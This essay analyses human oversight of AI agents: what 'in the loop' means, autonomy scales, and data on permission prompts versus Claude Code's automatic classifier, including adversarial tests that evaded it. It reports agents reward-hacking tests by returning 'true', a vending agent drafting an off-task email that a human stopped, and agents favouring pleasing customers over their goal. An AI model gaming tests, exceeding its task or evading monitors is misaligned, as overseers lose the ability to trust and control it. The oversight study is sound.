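# Taking the human out of the loop of autonomous agents: the aim, its assumptions and the ethical objections

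## What the human in the loop does

An autonomous agent is software that takes a goal, then chooses and carries out a series of steps towards it. Developers build most current agents around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. People have usually stayed involved by approving what the agent is about to do, reading what it has produced, or stopping it when it goes wrong. Some projects now aim to run their agents without this "human in the loop". The phrase covers several different jobs, and whether removing the person is sensible, or even permissible, depends on which of them the person was doing.

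Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because it can run with or without a human in the loop. When a programmer asks it to fix a fault, it reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, it stops to ask permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its March 2026 announcement of an alternative, that people using the default settings of the time could not start a large task and walk away.

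Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight with nobody answering permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agents try to raise scores on a set of measurements, and by morning they have finished code changes for people to review. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or appear to result from hostile text the agent has read. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions.

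Does the overnight run have a human in the loop? No person approved a command between evening and morning, but someone at Nuro chose the measurements and someone will read the code.

### In, on and out of the loop

The question concerns the period when an agent is at work, not its design and training. Oversight means monitoring, checking, stopping or overriding what a system does. A human is in the loop when the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when no person approves or watches the system's actions after someone has started it.

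Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "in" the loop from one "on" the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a human in the loop does not act until the person approves, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless the person redirects it. Older scales of automation treat this difference as just one more increment. On an influential scale from 2000, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time.

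A single label, such as "in the loop" or "on the loop", rarely fits everything a machine does. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, but can only influence emergency braking by adjusting its thresholds beforehand. Baum and Laux count such advance limits as a kind of on-the-loop control, provided someone can revise them in the light of experience, and they also count periodic review of the logs. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, reserves "on the loop" for an operator who stands by and can override the weapon. Under that narrower definition, a system that runs unwatched is out of the loop, however carefully someone wrote its rules.

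"Autonomy" is harder to define. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes it from automation. A washing machine repeats a fixed sequence, while a scouting robot has to adapt to surroundings it could not predict. The definitions the paper collects differ on how much human control autonomy allows. One from robotics requires operation without any external control for extended periods. The US Defense Science Board's 2012 definition allows self-government only within programmed boundaries. Even at the most autonomous end of the Board's range, an operator keeps some high-level supervision, so a system with no human involved would fall outside that range.

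Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This definition suits software agents best. It makes autonomy a design decision, separate from capability, so a simple agent can have more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action. Switching Claude Code from Manual to auto mode, for example, makes the agent more autonomous without making the model more capable.

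### Five jobs

A person who takes part in an agent's work may hold any of these jobs:

- setting the goal, including the limits the agent must respect
- approving actions before they take effect
- checking results once the work is finished
- stopping the system while it runs
- answering for the outcome, which can mean explaining it, putting it right or taking the blame

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated decisions, distinguishes nine roles for them. Some, such as correcting errors, concern how well the system performs. Others, such as protecting the dignity of the people a decision affects, would remain even if the system never made a mistake. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, because most regulators think of it that way, but they warn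 that the definition is misleading. It doesn't obviously cover the person who chose the goal months earlier, or the one who answers for the harm afterwards.

At Nuro, the classifier now approves commands, while people still set the goal and check the results. It is doubtful whether people can still stop the system, because an employee could interrupt the run only if awake and watching. The change of permission mode does not settle who is responsible for the code. The morning review may also be a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. If every change needs an engineer's sign-off before it enters the company's software, the human is still in the loop for the agent's releases, though not for its commands.

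Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's own usage study, reports that experienced users of Claude Code tend to stop approving each step and to interrupt more often when something looks unusual. The Decoder, an AI news site, read the same study as showing no great rise in interventions. On either reading, these users have given up approving each step but still supervise the agent. With an out-of-the-loop weapon, as Leveringhaus describes it, nobody approves the strike or supervises the weapon after launch, but a human programmer must still set its goal, for instance to attack enemy tanks and nothing else.

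A project can also keep a human job in name only. Someone who must click "approve" for every decision is a gate, but if the clicks involve no judgement, Baum and Laux do not count that person as an overseer. One possible cause is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests that are nearly all harmless. They point out that a perfunctory gate can satisfy the wording of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The EU's AI Act, however, requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, so the person needs the preparation and the means to intervene. A well-run switch may therefore protect people better than a careless gate.

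The description "no human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which job the human no longer does. Others can test and dispute a more specific claim, such as "No person approves the agent's commands, but an engineer reviews every change before release."

### Three sources of the phrase

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the human in the loop to three fields that each gave the person a different job, which explains part of the confusion about the role. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot and takes over if it fails. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, above all the use of force. In machine learning, the person supplies training data, typically through active learning, in which the system repeatedly selects the examples with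 the least certain predictions and an annotator labels them.

The user of an agent can now perform all three functions at once. A programmer who reads a prompt from Claude Code and approves the action is guarding against an accident and authorising the action, and may also be helping to train a later model if the developer collects such data. Preventing accidents takes sustained attention, authorisation takes legitimate authority, and labelling takes knowledge of the subject. The functions are also easy to separate, so a company could employ thousands of annotators during training and truthfully report that no human takes part in operation. People who disagree about whether a system has a human in the loop may have learned the phrase from different traditions.

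### Two scales of autonomy

Researchers have graded automation since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. Carmakers and regulators use a similar scale for driving automation. Two recent scales for AI agents measure different things.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, whose title states their conclusion, rank systems by how much of a program's course the language model determines. Their rungs, from lowest to highest, are these:

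| Type of system | What the model does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on the program's flow | The human |
| Router | Chooses which of the program's paths to follow | The human decides how functions work; the system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to it | The human decides what functions do; the system decides how to use them |
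| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what step comes next | The human decides which functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system |

Feng and colleagues rank agents by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | The user's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help |
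| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent meets an obstacle, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

Claude Code writes new programs and runs them, so by the wording of the first table it belongs at the top level, whether or not a programmer is approving its commands. The table lists "the system" as in control at that level, which is a poor description when a programmer can refuse any command that comes up for approval. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". A classifier and a list of forbidden actions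 are presumably constraints, in which case Claude Code falls below the top level, again with or without a programmer approving its commands.

The agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale differs between the afternoon and the overnight run. In the afternoon it has low autonomy, because it must consult its user before almost every step. The programmer is an approver in the everyday sense, but level 4, where the scale calls the user an approver, covers only agents that ask rarely. The overnight run fits level 4. It falls short of level 5 because auto mode can still return to the user after repeated blocks, whereas a level 5 agent keeps trying until it has solved the problem or found a way round it, and its user can intervene only by shutting it off.

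An agent can also rank high on Feng and colleagues' scale but lower on Mitchell and colleagues'. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that has only a calculator and does large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. They would call it highly autonomous, but it ranks no higher than the middle of Mitchell and colleagues' table unless it also controls its own sequence of steps. A developer can therefore move software up Mitchell and colleagues' scale by giving it more power, even if the same people stay involved, and up Feng and colleagues' scale by removing people, even if the software gains no power.

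Whether fully autonomous agents already exist depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, repeats a 2025 statement that they are not yet in operation. They are in daily use if writing and running new code is enough to qualify, but ordinary coding agents do not qualify if the design must give the user nothing except logs and an off-switch. Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. The compendium reproduces a scale named after the AI's role, on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels but describes the level 5 user as able only to monitor, which leaves out the off-switch.

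A weakness of the user-based scale is that the proposed test of an agent's level ignores how often the agent asks for help. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding a little more user involvement in each round until its success rate passes a threshold. The first help they add is approvals and rejections, which they treat as level 4. Claude Code in Manual mode might well need only approvals, which would put it at the same level as the overnight run. Counting the requests would distinguish Manual mode, which interrupts its user all afternoon, from the overnight run, which interrupts no one.

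Neither scale has a level for checking finished work or taking responsibility for it, so Nuro's morning review does not appear on either. A low level on Feng and colleagues' scale also doesn't guarantee that a person is present. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", because agents increasingly call on other agents. A level 1 agent waits for instructions at every turn, but those instructions can all come from another agent.

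## Why some projects want the human removed, and what they assume

Engineers were trying to take people out of the loop long before language-model agents existed. The earlier projects removed people from narrow, tedious jobs. Some current projects also aim to remove them from approving and checking work. The reasons for doing so rest on assumptions about people and machines that researchers have disputed for decades.

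### Earlier versions of the aim

In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto warning that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), described the company's answer as systems that manage themselves once an administrator has given them high-level objectives. "Autonomic" refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought. Software attached to each component would monitor it, analyse the readings, plan a change and carry it out.

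Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over the work in stages. At first the software would only collect information for administrators. Later it would suggest actions, and eventually it would make the lower-level decisions itself, leaving people with fewer, mostly higher-level ones. In one of their examples, an accounting system that nobody has to watch installs an upgrade, finds faulty output, goes back to the old version and works out which module caused the fault. It then sends a report to a software developer, who still has to fix the module.

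In a survey, Huebscher and McCann described the field's aim as decreasing human involvement, which falls well short of ending it. IBM explicitly rejected the idea that machines would take over all management tasks and make humans superfluous. A slide in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) presented that idea, named HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and answered "Wrong!" The next slide had administrators managing the system at a higher level.

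The phrase itself is the title of a 2016 review of Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when every trial is expensive. Shahriari, Swersky and colleagues, in *Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, give the example of CPLEX, an IBM program for scheduling and planning, which has 76 parameters that its designers must tune by hand. The task is to find

x* = arg max f(x), for x in X

where X is the set of permitted settings and f(x) is how well the system performs with the settings x. Nobody has a formula for f, so the only way to learn about it is to run the system with some settings and take a noisy measurement. The method keeps a statistical model of what f probably looks like. It uses the model to score untried settings, giving high scores where the model predicts good performance or is very uncertain. It tries the setting with the highest score, adds the result to its data,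 updates the model and repeats until the budget of trials runs out.

Automating this loop removes the person who used to choose the next x, but someone still has to decide what f measures and which settings belong in X. If a hospital uses CPLEX to schedule nurses, a person has to decide what makes one schedule better than another before the optimiser can search for better ones.

### Three reasons that projects give now

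StrongDM, a software company, has a team whose agents produce software that no person writes or reviews. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives the team's rules, including "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Engineers should also ask themselves "Why am I doing this?", with the implied answer that a model should be doing it instead. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, never says outright that people are slow or costly. An argument along those lines is still the most natural way to make sense of the rules:

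1. Recent models no longer accumulate errors over a long programming task. McCarthy dates the change to October 2024.
2. Models can write and test software far faster than people can. StrongDM can run thousands of test scenarios an hour.
3. A person who has to write or read the code holds the whole process to human speed.
4. People should therefore do neither.

The case for removing the human depends mostly on the claim about errors, because without it faster work would only produce mistakes faster. The argument from cost is weaker. McCarthy suggests that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Over 250 working days, that is $250,000 per engineer. At that price, the argument depends on each engineer producing much more software, because the company pays for both the engineer and the tokens.

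Andon Labs, a start-up that has AI agents run vending machines, a shop and a café, gives a different reason. "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage," according to its profile in Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*. The profile does not argue for this, but Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) supplies some of the material for an argument. With seven vending machines, the staff could still look at almost every customer interaction. They could not read everything the models produced, which included reasoning and messages between agents, so they set other models to watch for misbehaviour. A general version might run as follows:

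1. A person in the loop makes an agent safer only by reading and understanding what it is doing.
2. Agents already produce more than people can read, and the amount will grow.
3. A check that does not work is dangerous, because others rely on it.
4. Safety therefore has to come from something other than a person's attention.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that nobody should rely on the person alone. To justify removing the person, Andon Labs would also have to show that human review adds nothing to the automated checks or gets in their way. In a counterexample from its own report, one of the vending agents drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking to license algorithms, which had nothing to do with selling snacks, and a human review stopped it from being sent.

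The company also predicted, in a statement quoted by the trade news site blooloop, that "humans will not be able to stay in the loop". It added that this future is coming regardless, and that it would rather run such businesses first and monitor them. Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, gave a related purpose in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, which was to show people who think of AI as "just chatbots" something in the real world that is plainly more than that. Someone could accept these reasons for running an experiment and still hope that people stay in the loop.

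Johnson and Noorman (2017), in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, object to this kind of forecast in general. They argue that nobody should treat a technology's course as settled, because it depends on the decisions of engineers, investors, lawmakers, users and others. A prediction that people will leave the loop is partly a prediction about what companies such as Andon Labs will choose to build.

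For Sigil Wen, a developer who builds software agents that hold their own money, people are a barrier. Cookie (2026), in *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency*, reports Wen's reasoning, which comes down to this:

1. Today's AI systems are capable enough to do useful work by themselves.
2. They cannot act, because the internet assumes that its users are human. An agent cannot rent a server, register a domain name or pay a bill unless a person authorises it.
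3. The cost of running agents is falling towards zero, so they will soon far outnumber people online.
4. Agents should therefore have their own identities, wallets and servers.

Wen's announcement, as Bankless quotes it, promised technology that gives AI "write access to the world". The argument also assumes that it would be good for agents to act without anyone's permission. Wen treats permission as a technical obstacle, but some of the obstacles are deliberate. A bank checks a customer's identity partly so that someone can be found if the money turns out to be stolen. A wallet that skips this check removes that protection as well as the delay.

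Andon Labs and Wen make nearly opposite complaints. If human checks are a mirage, as Andon Labs argues, they stop too little, whereas Wen argues that they stop almost everything. Both could be right, because a check can delay harmless actions and still miss harmful ones. In that case the problem is inaccuracy, and a more accurate check would answer both complaints, whether a person or a machine carried it out.

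### Whether the work disappears or moves

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long held that automation moves human work and changes it more often than it removes it. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, use the example of a household robot. The robot may do many things by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, monitor it and control its progress, which takes different skills from doing the housework. They compare the promised benefits of automation with what happens in practice:

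| Promised benefit | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| The machine takes work off people | People get new mental work, often at bad moments |
| People need to know less | People need new skills, and may lack the context to make decisions because they have been out of the loop |
| People can concentrate on the right answer | People have more activities to keep track of |
| People make fewer errors | New errors arise when people and machines fail to coordinate |

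Another problem is that people tend to fill the time a machine saves with more work. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", according to which organisations use any improvement to raise the pace of work. StrongDM's spending target looks like an example. Its engineers no longer have to write code, but they now have to keep enough agents busy to spend $1,000 a day.

Others reached similar conclusions about particular fields. In *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems*, Barrett, Maglio and Kandogan observed administrators at work and warned that using automation to manage the complexity of systems like IBM's could make them harder to manage. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) rejects the beliefs that military automation needs fewer people, requires less operator training and produces fewer errors. David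 Mindell's book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) also disputes what its subtitle calls "the myths of autonomy".

The obvious reply is that earlier automation lacked general competence. An autopilot creates monitoring work that it cannot do itself, so a pilot has to do it. Kephart and Chess hoped to succeed "without fully solving the AI problem", so they never counted on a machine that could take over all the work left to administrators. Bradshaw and colleagues relied on the same limit. They expected even the brightest machines to remain narrow "for the foreseeable future", while people supplied broad reasoning and sensitivity to context. Their table also comes from a 1997 handbook chapter, so it reflects experience with machines much narrower than today's agents.

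That forecast has held up poorly. When Andon Labs' café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Software that can do this can also do some of the coordinating that earlier automation left to people. But the narrowness of automation was only one of the objections to removing people, and the reply is much stronger against some of them than others.

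### Removing one part and leaving the rest

A rule such as "no human review" suggests that a project can remove the reviewer without changing anything else. Bradshaw and colleagues call this assumption the substitution myth. When designers automate one subtask, they change how the remaining tasks depend on each other, and somebody has to manage the new dependencies.

Both companies' experience fits this description. StrongDM's engineers stopped reading code and then had to find new ways of testing it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes a similar, wider shift. As many engineers came to rely on AI to draft large portions of their code, human effort moved towards architecture, safety and reviewing how components fit together. Andon Labs' premise is that its businesses have no human decision-makers, but people still do the physical work.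 The company is the legal employer of the two people who work in its San Francisco shop. In the 2025 vending business, its staff also restocked the machines for a fee and handled refunds by hand.

This objection is much weaker against generally competent systems, because even if automation always creates new work, people no longer necessarily have to do it. At Andon Labs, models already did part of the monitoring that the vending agents required. A sufficiently capable system could also take over the diagnosis and coordination, which could greatly reduce the number of people involved.

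Some of the work would still be hard to hand over. A model that monitors another model may share its blind spots, especially if the two had similar training, whereas a person is likely to make different mistakes. Someone has to test for shared blind spots before relying on a model as the monitor. Other tasks require a body or a legal identity more than intelligence. Petersson joked that nobody at the company had found a programming interface for a coffee maker, though a more capable model with a robot may be able to use one. The shop's workers have a contract with a company because an AI agent could not give them one. Greater intelligence would not change that, because the law determines who can be an employer.

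### Autonomy from whom, and in what

Wen describes autonomy as something a developer can install by giving an agent a wallet and a server. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the word conflates self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, with self-directedness, freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

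A machine's self-sufficiency depends largely on how its makers built it and what they ask of it, while its self-directedness depends on what other people allow it to do. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on the theory of software agents, argued in 1995 that autonomy is relational in this sense, because an agent is autonomous from someone and with respect to something. The US Defense Science Board took a similar view in its 2012 report, which Bradshaw and colleagues quote. The report criticised developers for treating autonomy as a "widget" they could add to a machine, rather than as a capability of people and machines working together.

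On the relational view, Wen's agents are only partly autonomous. They make payments independently of their owners, but they rent computing from a service that Wen created and run on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Cookie reports that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that an agent that depends on a few central companies for its thinking is not yet autonomous. Even with the owner removed, other people can still switch the agent off, and the owner has no control over those people.

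There is a serious case for the opposite view, that autonomy is a property of the machine. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that an agent's autonomy depends on how far its behaviour comes from inside it. On her account, an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose by self-organisation instead of outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent would have to form its own plan of life and revise it in the light of experience.

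The idea behind Boden's measures is coherent, but they don't show whether a person is in the loop. A machine could score highly on all of them and still need a person's permission to spend a dollar, while a thermostat, which scores close to nothing, can run unsupervised for years.

Johnson and Noorman use drones to explain why the confusion matters in practice. Drones that can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it without help count as "autonomous", but an operator may still have to monitor them in irregular conditions, and so needs to know at every moment what they are doing. If people loosely call such drones autonomous, others may overlook the operator and conclude that nobody is responsible. Johnson and Noorman recommend specifying which tasks the machine performs by itself and under what conditions. By that standard, Petersson's "no human decision-makers" is better than "autonomous",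 because it at least specifies which task people no longer perform.

General competence has little bearing on any of this. It makes a machine more self-sufficient, which may be a good reason to give it more freedom. The Mars rovers show that refusing has drawbacks, but somebody still decides whether to grant that freedom.

### Stating the goal in advance

If nobody will be there to answer questions or correct misunderstandings, the instructions have to contain everything the person wants, or the agent has to work out the rest. Kephart and Chess wrote in 2003 that self-managing systems would greatly reduce human errors but magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying goals, and that such errors would be very hard to trace. Even an instruction as simple as "maximize utility" requires a person to specify how much of one good thing to give up for another. Kephart and Chess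 wanted designers to ensure that systems would behave reasonably even when the goal was wrong, and treated this as an engineering problem still to be solved.

*Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, by Shahriari and colleagues, includes an application that keeps a human in the loop because the goal is nearly impossible to state. Computer animators have to set parameters whose effects are hard to predict. They can easily compare examples, but they cannot write down a function whose maximum is the animation they have in mind, so the optimiser shows them examples and collects their feedback. People often find out what they want by seeing results, and a person who reviews an agent's work may be refining the goal as well as checking whether the agent has met it.

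StrongDM ran into a different version of the problem when its agents passed narrow tests by writing code that simply returned "true". This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The engineers had stated their goal in advance as a set of tests, and the agents met that goal exactly.

General competence is a better answer here than it was for autonomy. Older automation could only follow its instructions literally, while a capable agent can often tell what the user meant. But an agent can understand a goal without pursuing it. Andon Labs' 2025 vending agents had instructions to make a profit but regularly put pleasing customers first, and they did better after someone reminded them of the goal. Those agents used older models, and Lichtenberg reported that by June 2026 Petersson did not think humans could run the vending machine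 much better.

Competence will not help an agent discover a preference that its user has not yet formed, or choose between two users who want different things. The agent can recognise that the goal is unclear and ask, but asking puts a person back in the loop.

The projects' assumptions also conflict when taken to the extreme. Bradshaw and colleagues cite one group of researchers who define autonomy as generating one's own goals. By that definition, an agent that faithfully carries out someone else's goal is not autonomous, however little supervision it has. StrongDM and Andon Labs want agents that choose their own means. Wen's agents go somewhat further, since they must earn enough to pay for their own computing or stop running. Each therefore has an interest in staying solvent, whether or not its work is useful to anyone else.

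### Less human involvement as progress

Petersson would like a "meter" for how far AI is from replacing people, according to Lichtenberg. He estimates that a vending machine company is zero years away, a company like Walmart perhaps two, and health care perhaps five. This places very different kinds of work on a single scale that ends in full replacement. Andon Labs is more definite in a job advertisement on Y Combinator, which says that by 2027 the only software anyone will need around AI models is the safety protocols that align and control them.

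Bradshaw and colleagues reject a single scale of autonomy, because people and machines can divide each part of a job differently. The Defense Science Board recommended that the US military stop debating levels of autonomy, partly because developers had mistaken a description of systems for a plan of what to build next. A hospital could let agents do all its purchasing and keep people in charge of discharging patients, so no single level would describe the whole hospital.

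Removing people is sometimes clearly progress. Bradshaw and colleagues describe the Remote Agent, software that NASA designed to direct distant spacecraft. Signals to and from Earth took too long for a controller to deal with urgent problems or use unexpected chances to do science. Bradshaw and colleagues also accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some manufacturing jobs. In cases like these, removing people serves another purpose, such as saving the spacecraft, and one can check whether it did. StrongDM's spending target has no such purpose built in, so a team could meet it by running more agents without producing anything that anyone needed.

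Buterin's main objection to Wen was that projects that put autonomy ahead of usefulness do not create value, and that AI should strengthen people's abilities instead of replacing them. He also thought AI would grow rapidly anyway, so the important task was to steer it, not speed it up. Wen can reply that agents that earn enough to cover their own costs must be useful to somebody, or nobody would pay them. That is a fair point, but fraud also earns money, and a customer's payment does not show that anyone else is better off.

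Making agents more competent does not settle this disagreement, because Buterin did not complain that they were incapable. It does weaken the most common defence of human involvement, that people do the work better. Once an agent does a job as well as a person, anyone who still wants a person there has to give another reason. They might argue that only a person has the authority to make the decision, or that those affected are entitled to an explanation from somebody who can answer for the decision.

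## Approving and interrupting an agent's actions

Approving an agent's actions one at a time is the most literal way to keep a human in the loop. Programmers who use coding agents may answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, so researchers have been able to study how well people do it. People do it badly in its usual form, but it is harder to settle whether they would do better in another form and whether a machine can take over everything the job involves.

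### From permission prompt to automatic reviewer

A language model cannot delete a file by itself. It writes out a request, known as a tool call, and the program around the model decides whether to carry it out. With permission prompts switched on, a coding agent such as Claude Code works roughly like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as a command to delete a folder.
2. The program compares the call with its rules. It lets some calls through at once, such as those that only read a file, and the user can add others to the list.
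3. For anything else, the program pauses and shows the call to the user.
4. The user allows it, refuses it, or allows it along with all similar calls in future.
5. The program runs the call or reports the refusal, and the model chooses its next step.

Most approval prompts give the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that products mostly show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt included no explanation of what the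 command would do.

An automatic reviewer takes over steps 3 and 4. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer in Claude Code, called the classifier. It checks shell commands and web requests but not edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can review those later. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on each call, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons at length only about the calls it has flagged. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

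The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools have returned. Anthropic's engineers left these out so that neither the agent's reasoning nor text from a hostile web page could sway the classifier towards approval. The classifier therefore has to compare each command with what the user typed. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption.

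### Testers against the classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and published a comparison of auto mode with human approval to justify the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. According to Anthropic, the testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

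The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two stopped the command, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A person who approves commands the way these testers did adds almost nothing to the automatic check.

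The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but unless the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, part of the fall could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts differed from those who didn't. Most of the problem was present before fatigue could set in, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

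Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the study favored the classifier in some ways. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which is the kind of case a classifier built to block destructive actions should handle best. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier on synthetic examples designed to defeat it, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

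Evidence from real work shows the same pattern but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Unlike the testers, these users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in their work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

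### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the approval rate alone is not enough to tell. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A careful user who refuses those 10, along with 20 harmless requests that seem unnecessary, has an approval rate of 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 requests at random has the same rate, but approves nine or ten of the harmful ones.

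More generally, let h be the share of requests that are harmful, m the share of harmful requests that the user approves, and r the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − r)

If 1% of requests are harmful (h = 1%), a user who catches every harmful request and one who catches none will have approval rates one percentage point apart, provided they treat harmless requests the same way. The approval rate therefore mostly measures how often people turn down harmless requests. To find out whether users are paying attention, a researcher has to plant requests that a careful person would refuse, as the tester study did.

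The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may think harder about plans, which they can read in ordinary language, or plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous.

Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention, although respondents may overstate how careful they are. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

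Neither reviewing code carefully nor knowing the risks seems to stop developers from approving actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without a close look. So did 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about several of the riskiest types, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

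### Approving less, interrupting more

A user can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the original study behind the reports that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The data predate auto mode, so no classifier was reviewing actions in place of the people who had stopped approving them.

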